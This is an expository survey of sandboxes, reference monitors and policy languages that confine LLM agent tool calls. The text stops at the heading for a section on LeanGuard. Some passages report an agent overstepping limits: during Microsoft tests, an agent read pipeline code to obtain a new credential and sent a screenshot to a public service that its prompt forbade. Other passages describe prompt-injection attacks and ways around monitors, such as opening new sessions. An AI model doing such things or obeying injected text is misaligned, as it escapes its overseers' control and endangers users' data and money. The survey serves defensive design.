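# Restricted runtimes for LLM agent pipelines: how they mediate tool access and what they can guarantee

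## Agent pipelines, tool calls and reference monitors

An LLM agent pipeline is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) in a loop and carries out the actions the model proposes, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. A wrapper is a restricted runtime around the pipeline that controls which of these actions reach the outside world. It may contain a sandbox, which confines the pipeline's process through the operating system or a virtual machine, and a monitor, which checks each proposed action against written rules. Companies and open-source projects now offer such runtimes, but the ideas behind them come from the operating-system security of the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person using a shared computer.

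### The life of a tool call

A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named function with given arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the usual sequence. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. If one of them is send_email, which takes a recipient and a body, the model may respond with ordinary text or with the name send_email, a set of arguments in JSON and an identifier for the call. Nothing happens outside the model until the application's code parses the arguments, finds the matching function and runs it. The application then returns the output to the model, which produces either a final answer or further calls.

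The guide's sample code parses the arguments, then branches on the function's name to execute the call. If the name is send_email, the code sends the email to whatever address the arguments contain. OpenAI recommends a "strict" setting that makes the arguments reliably follow the schema, but this ensures only that they have the right form, so a well-formed address passes regardless of who owns it.

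*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for autonomous agents. The loop starts when an event arrives, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger. The runtime gathers the session history, stored memory and tool descriptions into a system prompt and starts a message list with that prompt and the user's request. It then calls the model on the list and appends the output. If the output is a tool call, the runtime runs the tool and appends the result as well. This repeats until the task ends or the loop reaches its limit. The basic loop has no check between parsing a call and running it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every web page the agent has fetched also sit in one list.

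The model has no permissions of its own, so the function runs with the pipeline's permissions, which can be broad. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw-style agents. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, and agents like it hold account credentials and keys for online services and can access local files. An email function with the user's credentials can write to anyone the user can, even when the task calls for one message to one colleague.

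### How those permissions turn to harm

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that steers a model away from its user's instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a travel agent program for a five-day trip to Paris. The program queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised, and the result includes an instruction to send $500 to the attacker's account. An undefended agent may make the payment. If it does, every component has still worked as its programmer intended, because the search returned text, the model emitted a valid call and the payment function sent the money.

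Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could issue commands by whistling. A redesign fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, but language models so far have no such channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency reasons that a total fix like the one available for databases may never come, because a model only ever predicts the next token. OpenAI likewise called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025).

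How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the attacker. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection through external content, found 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average across its models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, and fixed injection texts succeeded on at most 4% of them. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to about 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, rather than only corrupt an answer, succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 (8%) and GPT-5.5 (29%), both of which now have successors. The adaptive figures count a task as lost if any one attempt works, so they overstate the danger of a single visit to a hostile page but are relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

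Even without an attacker, a vague request to tidy up a project can lead a coding agent to delete more than its user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) is a benchmark for such cases. Each task comes in 32 wordings, with one list of objects the agent should change and another of objects it must leave alone. The agent runs its commands without human confirmation. Like an injected payment, its mistakes would be made through valid calls with genuine credentials.

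Good instructions in the prompt may well make failures rarer, but they cannot guarantee that an agent will never take a given action, because the only component that applies them is the model, whose behaviour is in doubt. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents usually set their limits this way, in text files that the runtime adds to the model's context. They point out that such text guides the model's output without enforcing anything, and that later context can override it. An injected instruction enters the same message list as the rule, and the model's next output depends on both.

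Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose requests go through a kernel. The kernel is the privileged core that controls access to files and devices. Tools then correspond to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, is the classic account of how to contain an untrusted user. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs on it. The panel concluded that the defence had to be part of whatever controlled the execution of those programs.

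The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program. The check compares the reference with a list of those authorised for the user on whose behalf the program runs. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson attached three requirements to any implementation:

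- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the checks can remove them.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape checking, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equated this with being capable of proof.

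Trial attacks could not replace such proof. Anderson reported that every known "tiger team", a group that tries to break into a system to test it, had so far succeeded. He argued that even if a team failed, the security of the system would still be unknown.

The requirements are hard to meet together, as the report's own example shows. On one commercial machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check while the operating system, GCOS III, worked on the program's behalf. This broke the rule that the monitor must always be invoked. If we count GCOS III itself as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

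Designers of agent monitors now measure their work against the same reference monitor requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between the model's client and the server that runs its tools. The proxy runs as a separate process that the agent cannot reach, and it applies fixed layers of rules that a reviewer can test one by one. The claim that it sees every call depends on the deployment having no other path to the tools. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) is more open than most papers about its monitor's shortcomings. The monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and it relies on matching surface syntax, which an adversary can get around.

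Anderson also wrote that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. Pirch and colleagues agree that retrofitting security into an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, and they cite this as the motive for wrappers, which leave the agent as it is and enforce the rules in the runtime that executes it. One of the two candidate designs in the 1972 report took a similar approach, putting the security kernel in a control program that gave each user a separate virtual machine running an operating system of the user's choice. The second volume warned that such separation might restrict data sharing too much for some applications. The same restriction is a problem for a personal assistant that needs its owner's mail, calendar and files.

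### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

A reference monitor can enforce permissive rules as faithfully as strict ones. For guidance on choosing the rules, later designers have relied on *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which offers eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. OpenAI's guide for developers advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already has. The guide's aim is to reduce the model's work, but the practice is similar to least privilege because it also limits what the model can control. If a refund function takes its order number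 from the application's code, the model's output cannot redirect the refund to a different order.

Zhang and colleagues apply the principle to data. Their design creates a short-lived agent for each task and gives it only the personal details that the task needs. Optimised prompts help select those details, so this part of the protection again depends on a model's behaviour. A separate filter with fixed rules backs up this selection.

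The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a legitimate recipient off a list of permitted addresses, the email fails and somebody complains. Leaving a dangerous address off a list of forbidden ones lets the email go out, perhaps without anyone noticing.

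### Policy, trusted base and complete mediation

A policy is a set of written rules for which actions the agent may take, in which state and after which earlier actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this by defining a monitor as a triple (μ₀, mdecide, mnext), where μ₀ is the monitor's initial state. The function mdecide takes the current state, a tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. After each step of the agent, mnext updates the state.

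In the simplest case, the state is the set of tools that the agent may use. For example, the set might start as {read_page, send_email}, with a policy that revokes send_email whenever the agent reads untrusted content. The monitor allows a call to send_email before the agent opens a web page, but denies the identical call afterwards because the set is now {read_page}. This rule is attractive because the monitor never has to determine whether the page contained an injection, but it also blocks a legitimate email about a harmless page.

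The trusted base comprises the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language with a monitor for tool calls. The proof assistant Lean has checked proofs about its core functions, but the trusted base still includes the compiler, the runtime, and the application's descriptions of its tools and classification of data sources. It can also include data that a rule relies on. Suppose a rule permits email only to the address that a company directory lists for a colleague. If an attacker has compromised the directory, the monitor applies the rule correctly but the message still goes to the wrong person. The directory is therefore part of the trusted base, even if nobody documented it as such. The model is not part of the trusted base, because *Agenra* aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

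Complete mediation, which some papers call effect exclusivity, means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the monitor. For example, if a pipeline's monitor checks only uses of send_email, adding a tool that runs arbitrary commands with network access lets data leave without a call to send_email, even if the monitor is unchanged. Complete mediation therefore depends on the whole system, and reading the monitor's code cannot establish it. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor at the point where the pipeline dispatches tools intercepts only the actions that the agent declares, so it puts its monitor lower down, where input and output cross the isolation layer.

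Saltzer and Schroeder also applied the condition to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. In the web-page example, a runtime that had stored "send_email: allowed" before the agent read the page would defeat the policy.

### What a guarantee is about

Claims about agent safety can be about the model, the pipeline's code or the boundary around both. Claims about the model describe what it tends to output, as the *BrowseSafe++* percentages do. Moon and Varshney argue in *Containment Verification* (2026) that methods acting on the model can cover at most tested inputs or an assumed distribution of inputs, because they depend on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

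The pipeline's code is conventional software, so a claim about it can cover every case. Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with no body that can return any action of the declared type, and prove that the surrounding code emits only events the policy permits. The proof assumes complete mediation but nothing about the model's training or intentions. It does not cover properties that depend on the meaning of the text, such as whether a message is truthful.

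A claim about the boundary concerns what can leave the process, even if the code inside has a bug. Moon and Varshney place sandboxes at this boundary, beneath the pipeline, and rate their guarantees as only empirical because engineers audit common sandboxes rather than prove them correct. That rating seems fair for the products they name, but not for boundaries in general. Anderson asked for a provable mechanism in 1972, and *Agenra* has proofs for the core of a monitor.

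In the email example, a claim about the model might be that it wrote to a stranger in 2% of test runs. A claim about the pipeline's code might be that no tool call can make it pass an unlisted address to the mail function. A claim about the sandbox might be that the process can connect only to the company's mail server. The sandbox's restriction would hold even if the pipeline had a bug, but the mail server would still accept a message to a stranger, so a component with access to the recipient's address has to check it.

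## Placing a pipeline inside a restricted runtime

A wrapper usually runs the agent in an isolated process with a limited view of the filesystem, sends the agent's network traffic through a proxy and keeps credentials where the agent cannot read them. Wrappers are older than language models. *Secure Composition of Insecure Components* studied them around software downloaded from partly trusted sources, because users could rarely verify that it behaved well. Agents are harder to wrap because their permissions must be restricted while still letting them do many privileged things, a difficulty described in akingscote's survey of current products, *Sandboxing and AI* (2026).

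### Isolating the process

Programs that run under one user account can generally read the same files, use the same network connection and see each other running. On Linux, namespaces give a group of processes a separate view of these resources. A process in a new network namespace, for example, has no route to other networks until someone adds one.

System-call filters limit which system calls a process can make to the kernel. The Linux version, seccomp, checks each call's number and raw arguments, so it can stop a process from opening network sockets. It cannot read a file name stored in the process's memory, so it cannot allow one file and refuse another. That requires namespaces or the kernel's separate file-access rules. On macOS, the kernel uses a mechanism called Seatbelt to check file and network operations against a profile.

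Containers combine several of these Linux features. They start quickly and run existing software, which suits an agent that needs compilers and command-line tools. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a process that exploits a kernel bug through a permitted system call may escape its container. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, reduces this risk. It is an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed process's system calls itself and makes a much smaller range of calls to the real kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under it, and some programs do not run at all.

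A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which the processor's virtualization hardware separates from the host. Microsoft uses microVMs for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) explains that Microsoft rejected containers because they share a kernel, and that microVMs still start fast enough for interactive use.

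WebAssembly is an instruction format whose programs have their own block of memory and cannot make system calls directly. They can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. Akamai sells a WebAssembly sandbox for agents and the code they write, but existing programs need to be recompiled and sometimes rewritten to run in WebAssembly. AWS's Rex also restricts access to the host, but does so through a scripting language. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*, the script engine requires authorization for every operation on the host. If a script lacks that authorization, it receives an error and the host stays untouched.

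Open-source runtimes for developers' own machines often use the lighter methods. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime restricts a single command or tool server, using namespaces on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, without requiring changes to the program inside. NVIDIA's OpenShell also restricts an agent's files and processes at the operating-system level, and checks its outgoing connections at a proxy.

### Files and network connections

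A sandbox's file rules can hide most of the disk from the agent, expose some folders as read-only and let the agent write only to its project. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a prototype in which each shell command writes to a temporary layer on top of the real files. The sandbox checks the changes for violations when the command exits.

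The sandbox removes every network route to the outside except one, which leads to a proxy running outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the destination of each request against a list of allowed hosts and refuses requests to any other host. If a program tries to connect directly, the connection fails.

A list of hosts is a coarse control because it can't distinguish between requests to the same domain. Adam and colleagues give the example of a social media site, where an agent with sensitive data in its context might safely read a post but should not write one. A proxy can tell these requests apart only if it reads them, which for encrypted traffic means decrypting and re-encrypting it. The proxy then needs rules about request methods and paths as well as hosts, and somebody has to write them for each service.

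Microsoft says the Azure SRE Agent's sandbox denies outgoing traffic by default. But *Network integration*, its guide for the agent's operators, lists three network modes and gives "Unrestricted" as the default, though it recommends that mode only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so a customer who wants outgoing traffic blocked by default would do well to check the setting.

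### Credentials outside the sandbox

An agent that pushes code to GitHub needs a key, and any program in the sandbox may be able to read a key stored there. A list of allowed hosts gives limited protection because, as Microsoft points out, a thief would often send a stolen key to a host the agent has to reach. GitHub is one example. Credential brokering avoids the problem by keeping the key outside the sandbox. The agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key as the request leaves.

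In Microsoft's design, tools such as git ask for a credential in the usual way but receive an opaque handle. The proxy accepts each handle only for the tool call that requested it, and only for one destination, one operation and one use. A handle for pushing to one repository does not work for another, and a copy left in a log is useless once the request has finished. However, the proxy becomes part of the trusted base because it can read the agent's requests and obtain real credentials.

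Microsoft's *Security overview* of the same product is less clear about where the credential goes. In its step-by-step account, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. Further down, the same page describes the proxy attaching the token, so that the tool's code never handles it. Malicious code in the tool's process could steal a valid token in the first version but not in the second.

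Neither version protects secrets that reach the agent as ordinary data. During one investigation, the Azure SRE Agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and saved a copy to its memory with a reminder to leave it alone. Microsoft is now piloting a filter that removes recognised secrets from tool output before the model receives it. Brokering also doesn't prevent misuse. If the policy lets the agent delete a branch, the proxy will attach the credential even when the deletion is a mistake.

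### One file read and one web request

Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026 as a preview for Macs, combines all these layers. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Seatbelt sandbox with four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for tool servers and a gateway for network traffic. The broker handles servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Each checkpoint sends actions to a policy engine, which blocks any that no rule permits. All four checkpoints record events in a shared history.

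Suppose a support agent in the box has to read a customer's file and then query a supplier's website. One of Zorz's example rules blocks outgoing web requests after the agent has read anything in the customer-data directory. The file read would go as follows:

1. The model proposes a shell command that prints the file, and the pipeline parses the call as it would without a wrapper.
2. Strands Box routes the command to its shell interpreter, which asks the policy engine about the read.
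3. A rule permits it, so the interpreter reads the file and records the event in the history.
4. The pipeline adds the file's contents to the message list and calls the model again.

The model next proposes a request to the supplier, with a placeholder where the supplier's key should be. The request has to go through the gateway because the sandbox blocks every other way out. The gateway passes the request to the engine, which finds the earlier read in the history and blocks it. When a rule blocks a request, the agent can receive an HTTP 403 error that names the rule. If the agent had not read the file, the gateway would have replaced the placeholder with the real key and sent the request on.

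The result depends on how the user set up access to the directory. Strands Box also lets users grant files directly in a configuration file, box.toml. The operating system still confines the agent to those files, but reads bypass the policy engine and are not recorded in the history. If the user had granted the customer-data directory this way, the agent could read the same file and the request to the supplier would still go through. A user who wants a rule to depend on whether the agent has read a file has to avoid granting that file directly, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

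The rule would also need an exception for any pipeline that calls a hosted model from inside the runtime. Such a pipeline must stay connected to the model's provider, or it will stop working as soon as it reads a customer's file. The next model call then sends the contents of that file to the provider.

### Where the check can sit

Strands Box wraps the whole pipeline, but a wrapper can also cover only part of it. The wrapper's position affects what it can check and how much code a developer has to change.

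| Position | What it sees | What it misses | Changes to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the pipeline's process | Function calls with their actual arguments, and the pipeline's own data | Child processes, code that avoids the checked functions, and tampering from within the process | Yes, in its code or libraries |
| At tool dispatch | The name and arguments of each tool call, and the session so far | Whatever the tool does once it starts | Usually, unless the pipeline already has a hook there |
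| As a proxy before tool servers | Requests and replies between any client and the servers | Local tools, and the servers' own side effects | Only the address of the server |
| Around the whole pipeline | Files, processes and network connections | The purpose of an action, and encrypted content unless a proxy decrypts it | Normally none |

Microsoft moved away from the first position after incidents in its own tests. The original Azure SRE Agent kept the pipeline, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine. When the agent's GitHub credential expired during an early test, it studied the pipeline's source code and obtained a new one, with a researcher completing the login. The design depended on only the pipeline issuing credentials, but the agent could read the code that issued them. In another incident, the agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot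 to a public text-recognition service. The network allowed the request even though the prompt forbade it.

Neither case involved an attacker. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the process would not have helped, because the code they were meant to control could inspect, change or stop them. The company now keeps the agent's loop in a trusted runtime and runs tools and model-written code in a microVM, with a narrow interface between them. According to its *Security overview*, each tool call starts a new process, and the system ends that process and all its child processes when the call finishes.

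Strands Agents, AWS's open-source agent project, distinguishes this arrangement, in which the agent stays outside and uses a sandbox, from one that puts the entire agent inside. Keeping the loop outside protects it from the code that the model writes, but the sandbox does not confine tools that run beside the loop. Microsoft's *Network requirements* shows how this affects customers who route the agent's sandbox traffic through their own virtual network. Several built-in tools, as well as connectors to remote tool servers, run in the trusted runtime, and their traffic leaves by a different path, so it would bypass a customer's firewall on the virtual network.

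Agentao, an open-source runtime that other applications can embed, checks tool calls at dispatch. The paper *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) defines a decision function that takes a tool, its arguments, the runtime's state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. PROMPT means a person or the host application must confirm the call. The function first refuses calls that break fixed safety rules, then applies, in order, the limits of read-only mode, any prohibitions for the current run, the host's rules and the rules of the chosen permission mode. The runtime records each decision and the start and end of each call it executes, so the host can reconstruct what happened.

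Two details of this procedure weaken it as a security boundary. Read-only mode relies on a flag attached to each tool, so a tool with the wrong flag gets past that check. And if no rule matches a call, Agentao allows it unless the tool requires confirmation, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The host can add stricter rules. Jin and colleagues write that their system "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They place the host application and the enforcement code in the trusted base, and assume that the operating system's permissions and process isolation work as documented. They claim that the runtime makes an agent easier to govern and inspect, which seems about right for a check at this position. Once the function has approved a shell command, what the command can do depends on the sandbox beneath it.

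A proxy before the tool servers works with any pipeline that uses them, but it has access only to what the client asked for. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes text to a file and also reports the text's size to a metrics service, a step its description omits. The proxy would receive only a well-formed request to write a file. If the text were a company's unreleased code, even reporting its size could be a leak.

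The outermost position suits agents whose code the user cannot easily change. Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* lists Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, among those that Strands Box can run. An operating-system boundary alone lacks the detail needed to check, for example, who receives an email. The interpreters and gateway in Strands Box add some of that detail, but they also add code that must be trusted.

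### Brooker's case for a box

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS who works on agent safety, makes the general argument for control outside the agent. His *Agent Safety is a Box* starts from the premise that a model's output has no effect until a tool acts on it, so safety can focus on what the tools do. People choose agents over fixed workflows because agents can work around unforeseen obstacles. In another post (2026), Brooker gives this persistence as the reason agents need a policy and a box. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds may also work around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose.

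The more freedom an agent has, the harder it is to reason about what it may do, and strong guarantees are difficult to get from controls inside the agent, such as prompts and steering. Brooker values these controls for making agents succeed more often but considers them insufficient for safety. His box is a deterministic layer that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. In AWS's cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated environment that blocks all network traffic except to a gateway, which enforces the policy. The isolation gives the gateway complete mediation over the agent's network traffic, which a proxy alone would lack.

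His example is a refund tool. If the box allows one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose on each order whatever the agent reads or decides. The sample policy in the post is weaker because it requires each refund to be under 500 but does not limit how many are made, so on its own it would let an agent refund the same order repeatedly. The box can provide the certainty Brooker wants only for limits that someone has written down.

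A box also limits an agent's flexibility, although Brooker attributes this loss to controls inside the agent. The model can consider any plan, but the box blocks some actions that a good plan might need. Microsoft currently lets its Azure SRE Agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The company calls this safe but complains that it treats every change alike, from a routine restart to a serious intervention. Strands Box allows finer rules, but Brooker acknowledges that they can be hard to read and write. He also told Help Net Security that Strands Box's interpreters and protocol handling enlarge the trusted base, and that bugs in them "could mean bypassed policy".

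Adam and colleagues tested the cost directly. They recorded sessions between a coding agent and a tool server and replayed them under different protections. There were three scenarios, each with a version that the user intended and a harmful variant:

- The agent saves a key to a project file and edits a shell configuration file, or writes the key file to the wrong place.
- The agent works on sensitive code with an honest tool, or with one that secretly reports usage data.
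- The agent publishes a project to GitHub with a harmless settings file, or with one that contains a secret key.

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, with one fixed policy around the whole tool server, correctly allowed or blocked the action in three of the six cases. It blocked the misplaced file, but also the shell configuration edit that the user had asked for. In the other two scenarios it allowed both versions, because its policy could not distinguish sensitive data from other data. This result is more about fixed policies than about sandbox-runtime itself. Blocking all network access would have stopped both leaks, but also prevented the agent from publishing anything. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off restrictions like that quickly.

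Adam and colleagues' prototype is meant to recover the lost flexibility by identifying what each tool can do. An analyser traces data through the tool's source code and lists its possible effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. It would catch the undisclosed metrics report, for example. But because the analyser covers every possible run, it cannot determine which file a tool will write to when the path is supplied in the call. Used alone, it made the right decision in five of the six cases and wrongly blocked the legitimate file edits in the other.

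The full prototype therefore adds small sandboxes inside the tool. The tool's developer replaces each ordinary file or network function with a version that checks a policy supplied with the call. The analyser then confirms that no unprotected effect remains and that nothing in the tool can alter the policy before the check. This combination got all six cases right. When the settings file held a secret, the prototype could hide that file from the publishing command while still giving it access to the rest of the project.

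Six replayed cases demonstrate the approach but provide little evidence about error rates in practice. The approach also requires more work from developers than any other wrapper described here, because they have to change both the tools and the client that calls them. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript. For a remote server, the client would also need cryptographic evidence that the running program matches the code that the analyser checked. The experiment supplied the prototype with a suitable policy for each request, but in a real deployment a person or another model would have to write it.

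## Checking each tool call against a policy

A tool call is structured data, so ordinary code can decide whether to allow it without calling a model. How much the monitor can enforce depends on what its rules can refer to. The simplest rules check the text of the arguments. More expressive ones compare an argument with a list of permitted values, with earlier calls or with the current state of a database.

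*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that starts by extracting every string from a call's arguments and comparing it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It blocked all 48 attacks in the team's own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all legitimate database queries containing an "or". A scan like this can catch a suspicious-looking command, but it can't catch a payment to the wrong account if the text looks normal. To stop such a payment, the policy has to specify which accounts are allowed.

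### Rules about one call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write policies as lists of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, which the agent should post to the user's own Slack account, alice. Two of the rules for this task are:

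```
allow read_emails    when { recent == 20 }
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent proposes a send_email call to do this, Progent finds no rules for that tool and blocks the call. If a tool has rules, Progent checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them, and applies the first whose conditions hold. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal and encourages it to continue with the user's task.

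A fixed policy for a general assistant would have to allow every call that any task might need. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, but by then an attacker's text may influence it, so Progent checks whether a proposed policy would allow any new calls. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, to test whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows and A(P′) is the set that the proposed policy P′ allows. If so, Progent adopts P′ immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval, even if P′ also removes some calls. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

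Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against assistants with banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. That makes the results more impressive in one way, but it also means that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to them. The low figures reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed a decision.

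Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. For example, if the user asks for a product recommendation, injected text may lead the agent to recommend the attacker's product without making a forbidden call.

Cedar, AWS's open-source authorization language, also decides on one request at a time. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), its cloud service checks tool calls against Cedar policies at a gateway outside the agent's code. A Cedar rule covers a principal (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource, and may add conditions. With the names shortened, a rule that lets an agent look up account balances is:

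```
permit (principal, action == "get_account_balance",
        resource == "my-gateway");
```

AWS explains that the gateway blocks all calls by default and that policies permit particular ones. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

Cedar always returns the same answer for the same request and policies, whatever the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), auditing and automated analysis of Cedar policies both rely on this. The drawback is that Cedar alone cannot express a limit on the total of several transfers, or a ban on outside emails after the agent has read a confidential file. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own policies, which also check each request separately, and leaves rules about the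 order of actions to future work.

### Rules about earlier calls

Many ordinary business rules concern order. A shop may require its agent to identify a customer before it opens any of their orders, for instance. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. It keeps a trace of each call's inputs and output, together with relevant facts about the tools' state. Slightly simplified, the shop's rule is:

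```
Before( get_order_details(order_id = o),
        f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
        output(f) == owner(o) )
```

Before the agent opens an order, it must already have looked up the user who owns it, so a customer who identifies herself correctly still cannot see somebody else's order. The trace might not contain the owner's identity, so the tool's developer supplies a read-only function that fetches it.

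When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logic, and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. It accepts the call only if the solver confirms that one could, so an inconclusive result also blocks the call. With open-weight models, Agent-C works during text generation and can discard just the offending part of a call. Commercial providers do not expose enough of the model's output probabilities for that, so Agent-C requests a whole new call instead.

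Agent-C also has an After rule, which could require the agent to close every file it opens. No single call breaks this rule, because the agent might still close the file later. If the model tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it cannot make the model close the file. Blocking calls is enough to enforce safety properties, whose violations show within a finite part of a run, but not to force the agent to take a required action.

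Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Conformance with the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both since superseded. Utility, which counts tasks completed within the policy, rose by about four points for each. They also tested AgentSpec, an earlier rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement action. Open-weight models averaged 38% conformance with neither system, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They note that AgentSpec rules cannot refer to the state of the tools, which may explain much of the gap. But they also wrote the AgentSpec rules, so some of the gap could come from how they translated the policy.

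Dogwood, which AWS released in mid-2026, adds history to Cedar, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account that it looked up within the past hour. In shortened form:

```
permit (principal, action == "transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h get_account_balance::response {
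    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount }
};
```

The monitor records a "request" event when it authorizes a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds and an "error" when the call fails or a policy denies it. This rule requires a response event, so the account number must come from the lookup tool and cannot be invented by the model. The model can still pick the wrong account among several it has looked up. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request.

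The choice between requests and responses matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes an AWS example with a $5,000 limit and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. No transfer has finished when the monitor checks the others, so a policy that adds up responses allows all three, while one that adds up requests denies the third. But checking requests is not always safer, because the history includes the request under review. AWS's policy for single-use approvals permits a transfer only if no other has completed since the approval. If it checked for requests instead, each transfer would block itself. The published policy seems to depend on the agent waiting for one transfer to finish before requesting the next.

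Dogwood's history covers a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session resets every count, so a caller who can open new sessions can get around a limit on the number of calls. A wrapper that relies on such limits would have to prevent the agent from controlling the identifier. The history also needs trusted timestamps and authenticated events, which adds an event log to the trusted base. Policies with history conditions cannot use the automated analysis available for Cedar. According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason.

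*Sapien* (2026) instead uses policies that describe whole sequences of permitted calls, written as regular expressions extended with variables that carry data from one call to the next. The monitor allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could be the start of a permitted sequence. A policy may also contain conditions in plain language, which a language model classifies. These can cover questions of meaning that fixed rules miss, but the decision then depends partly on a model again.

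### LeanGuard: evidence, rules and proof

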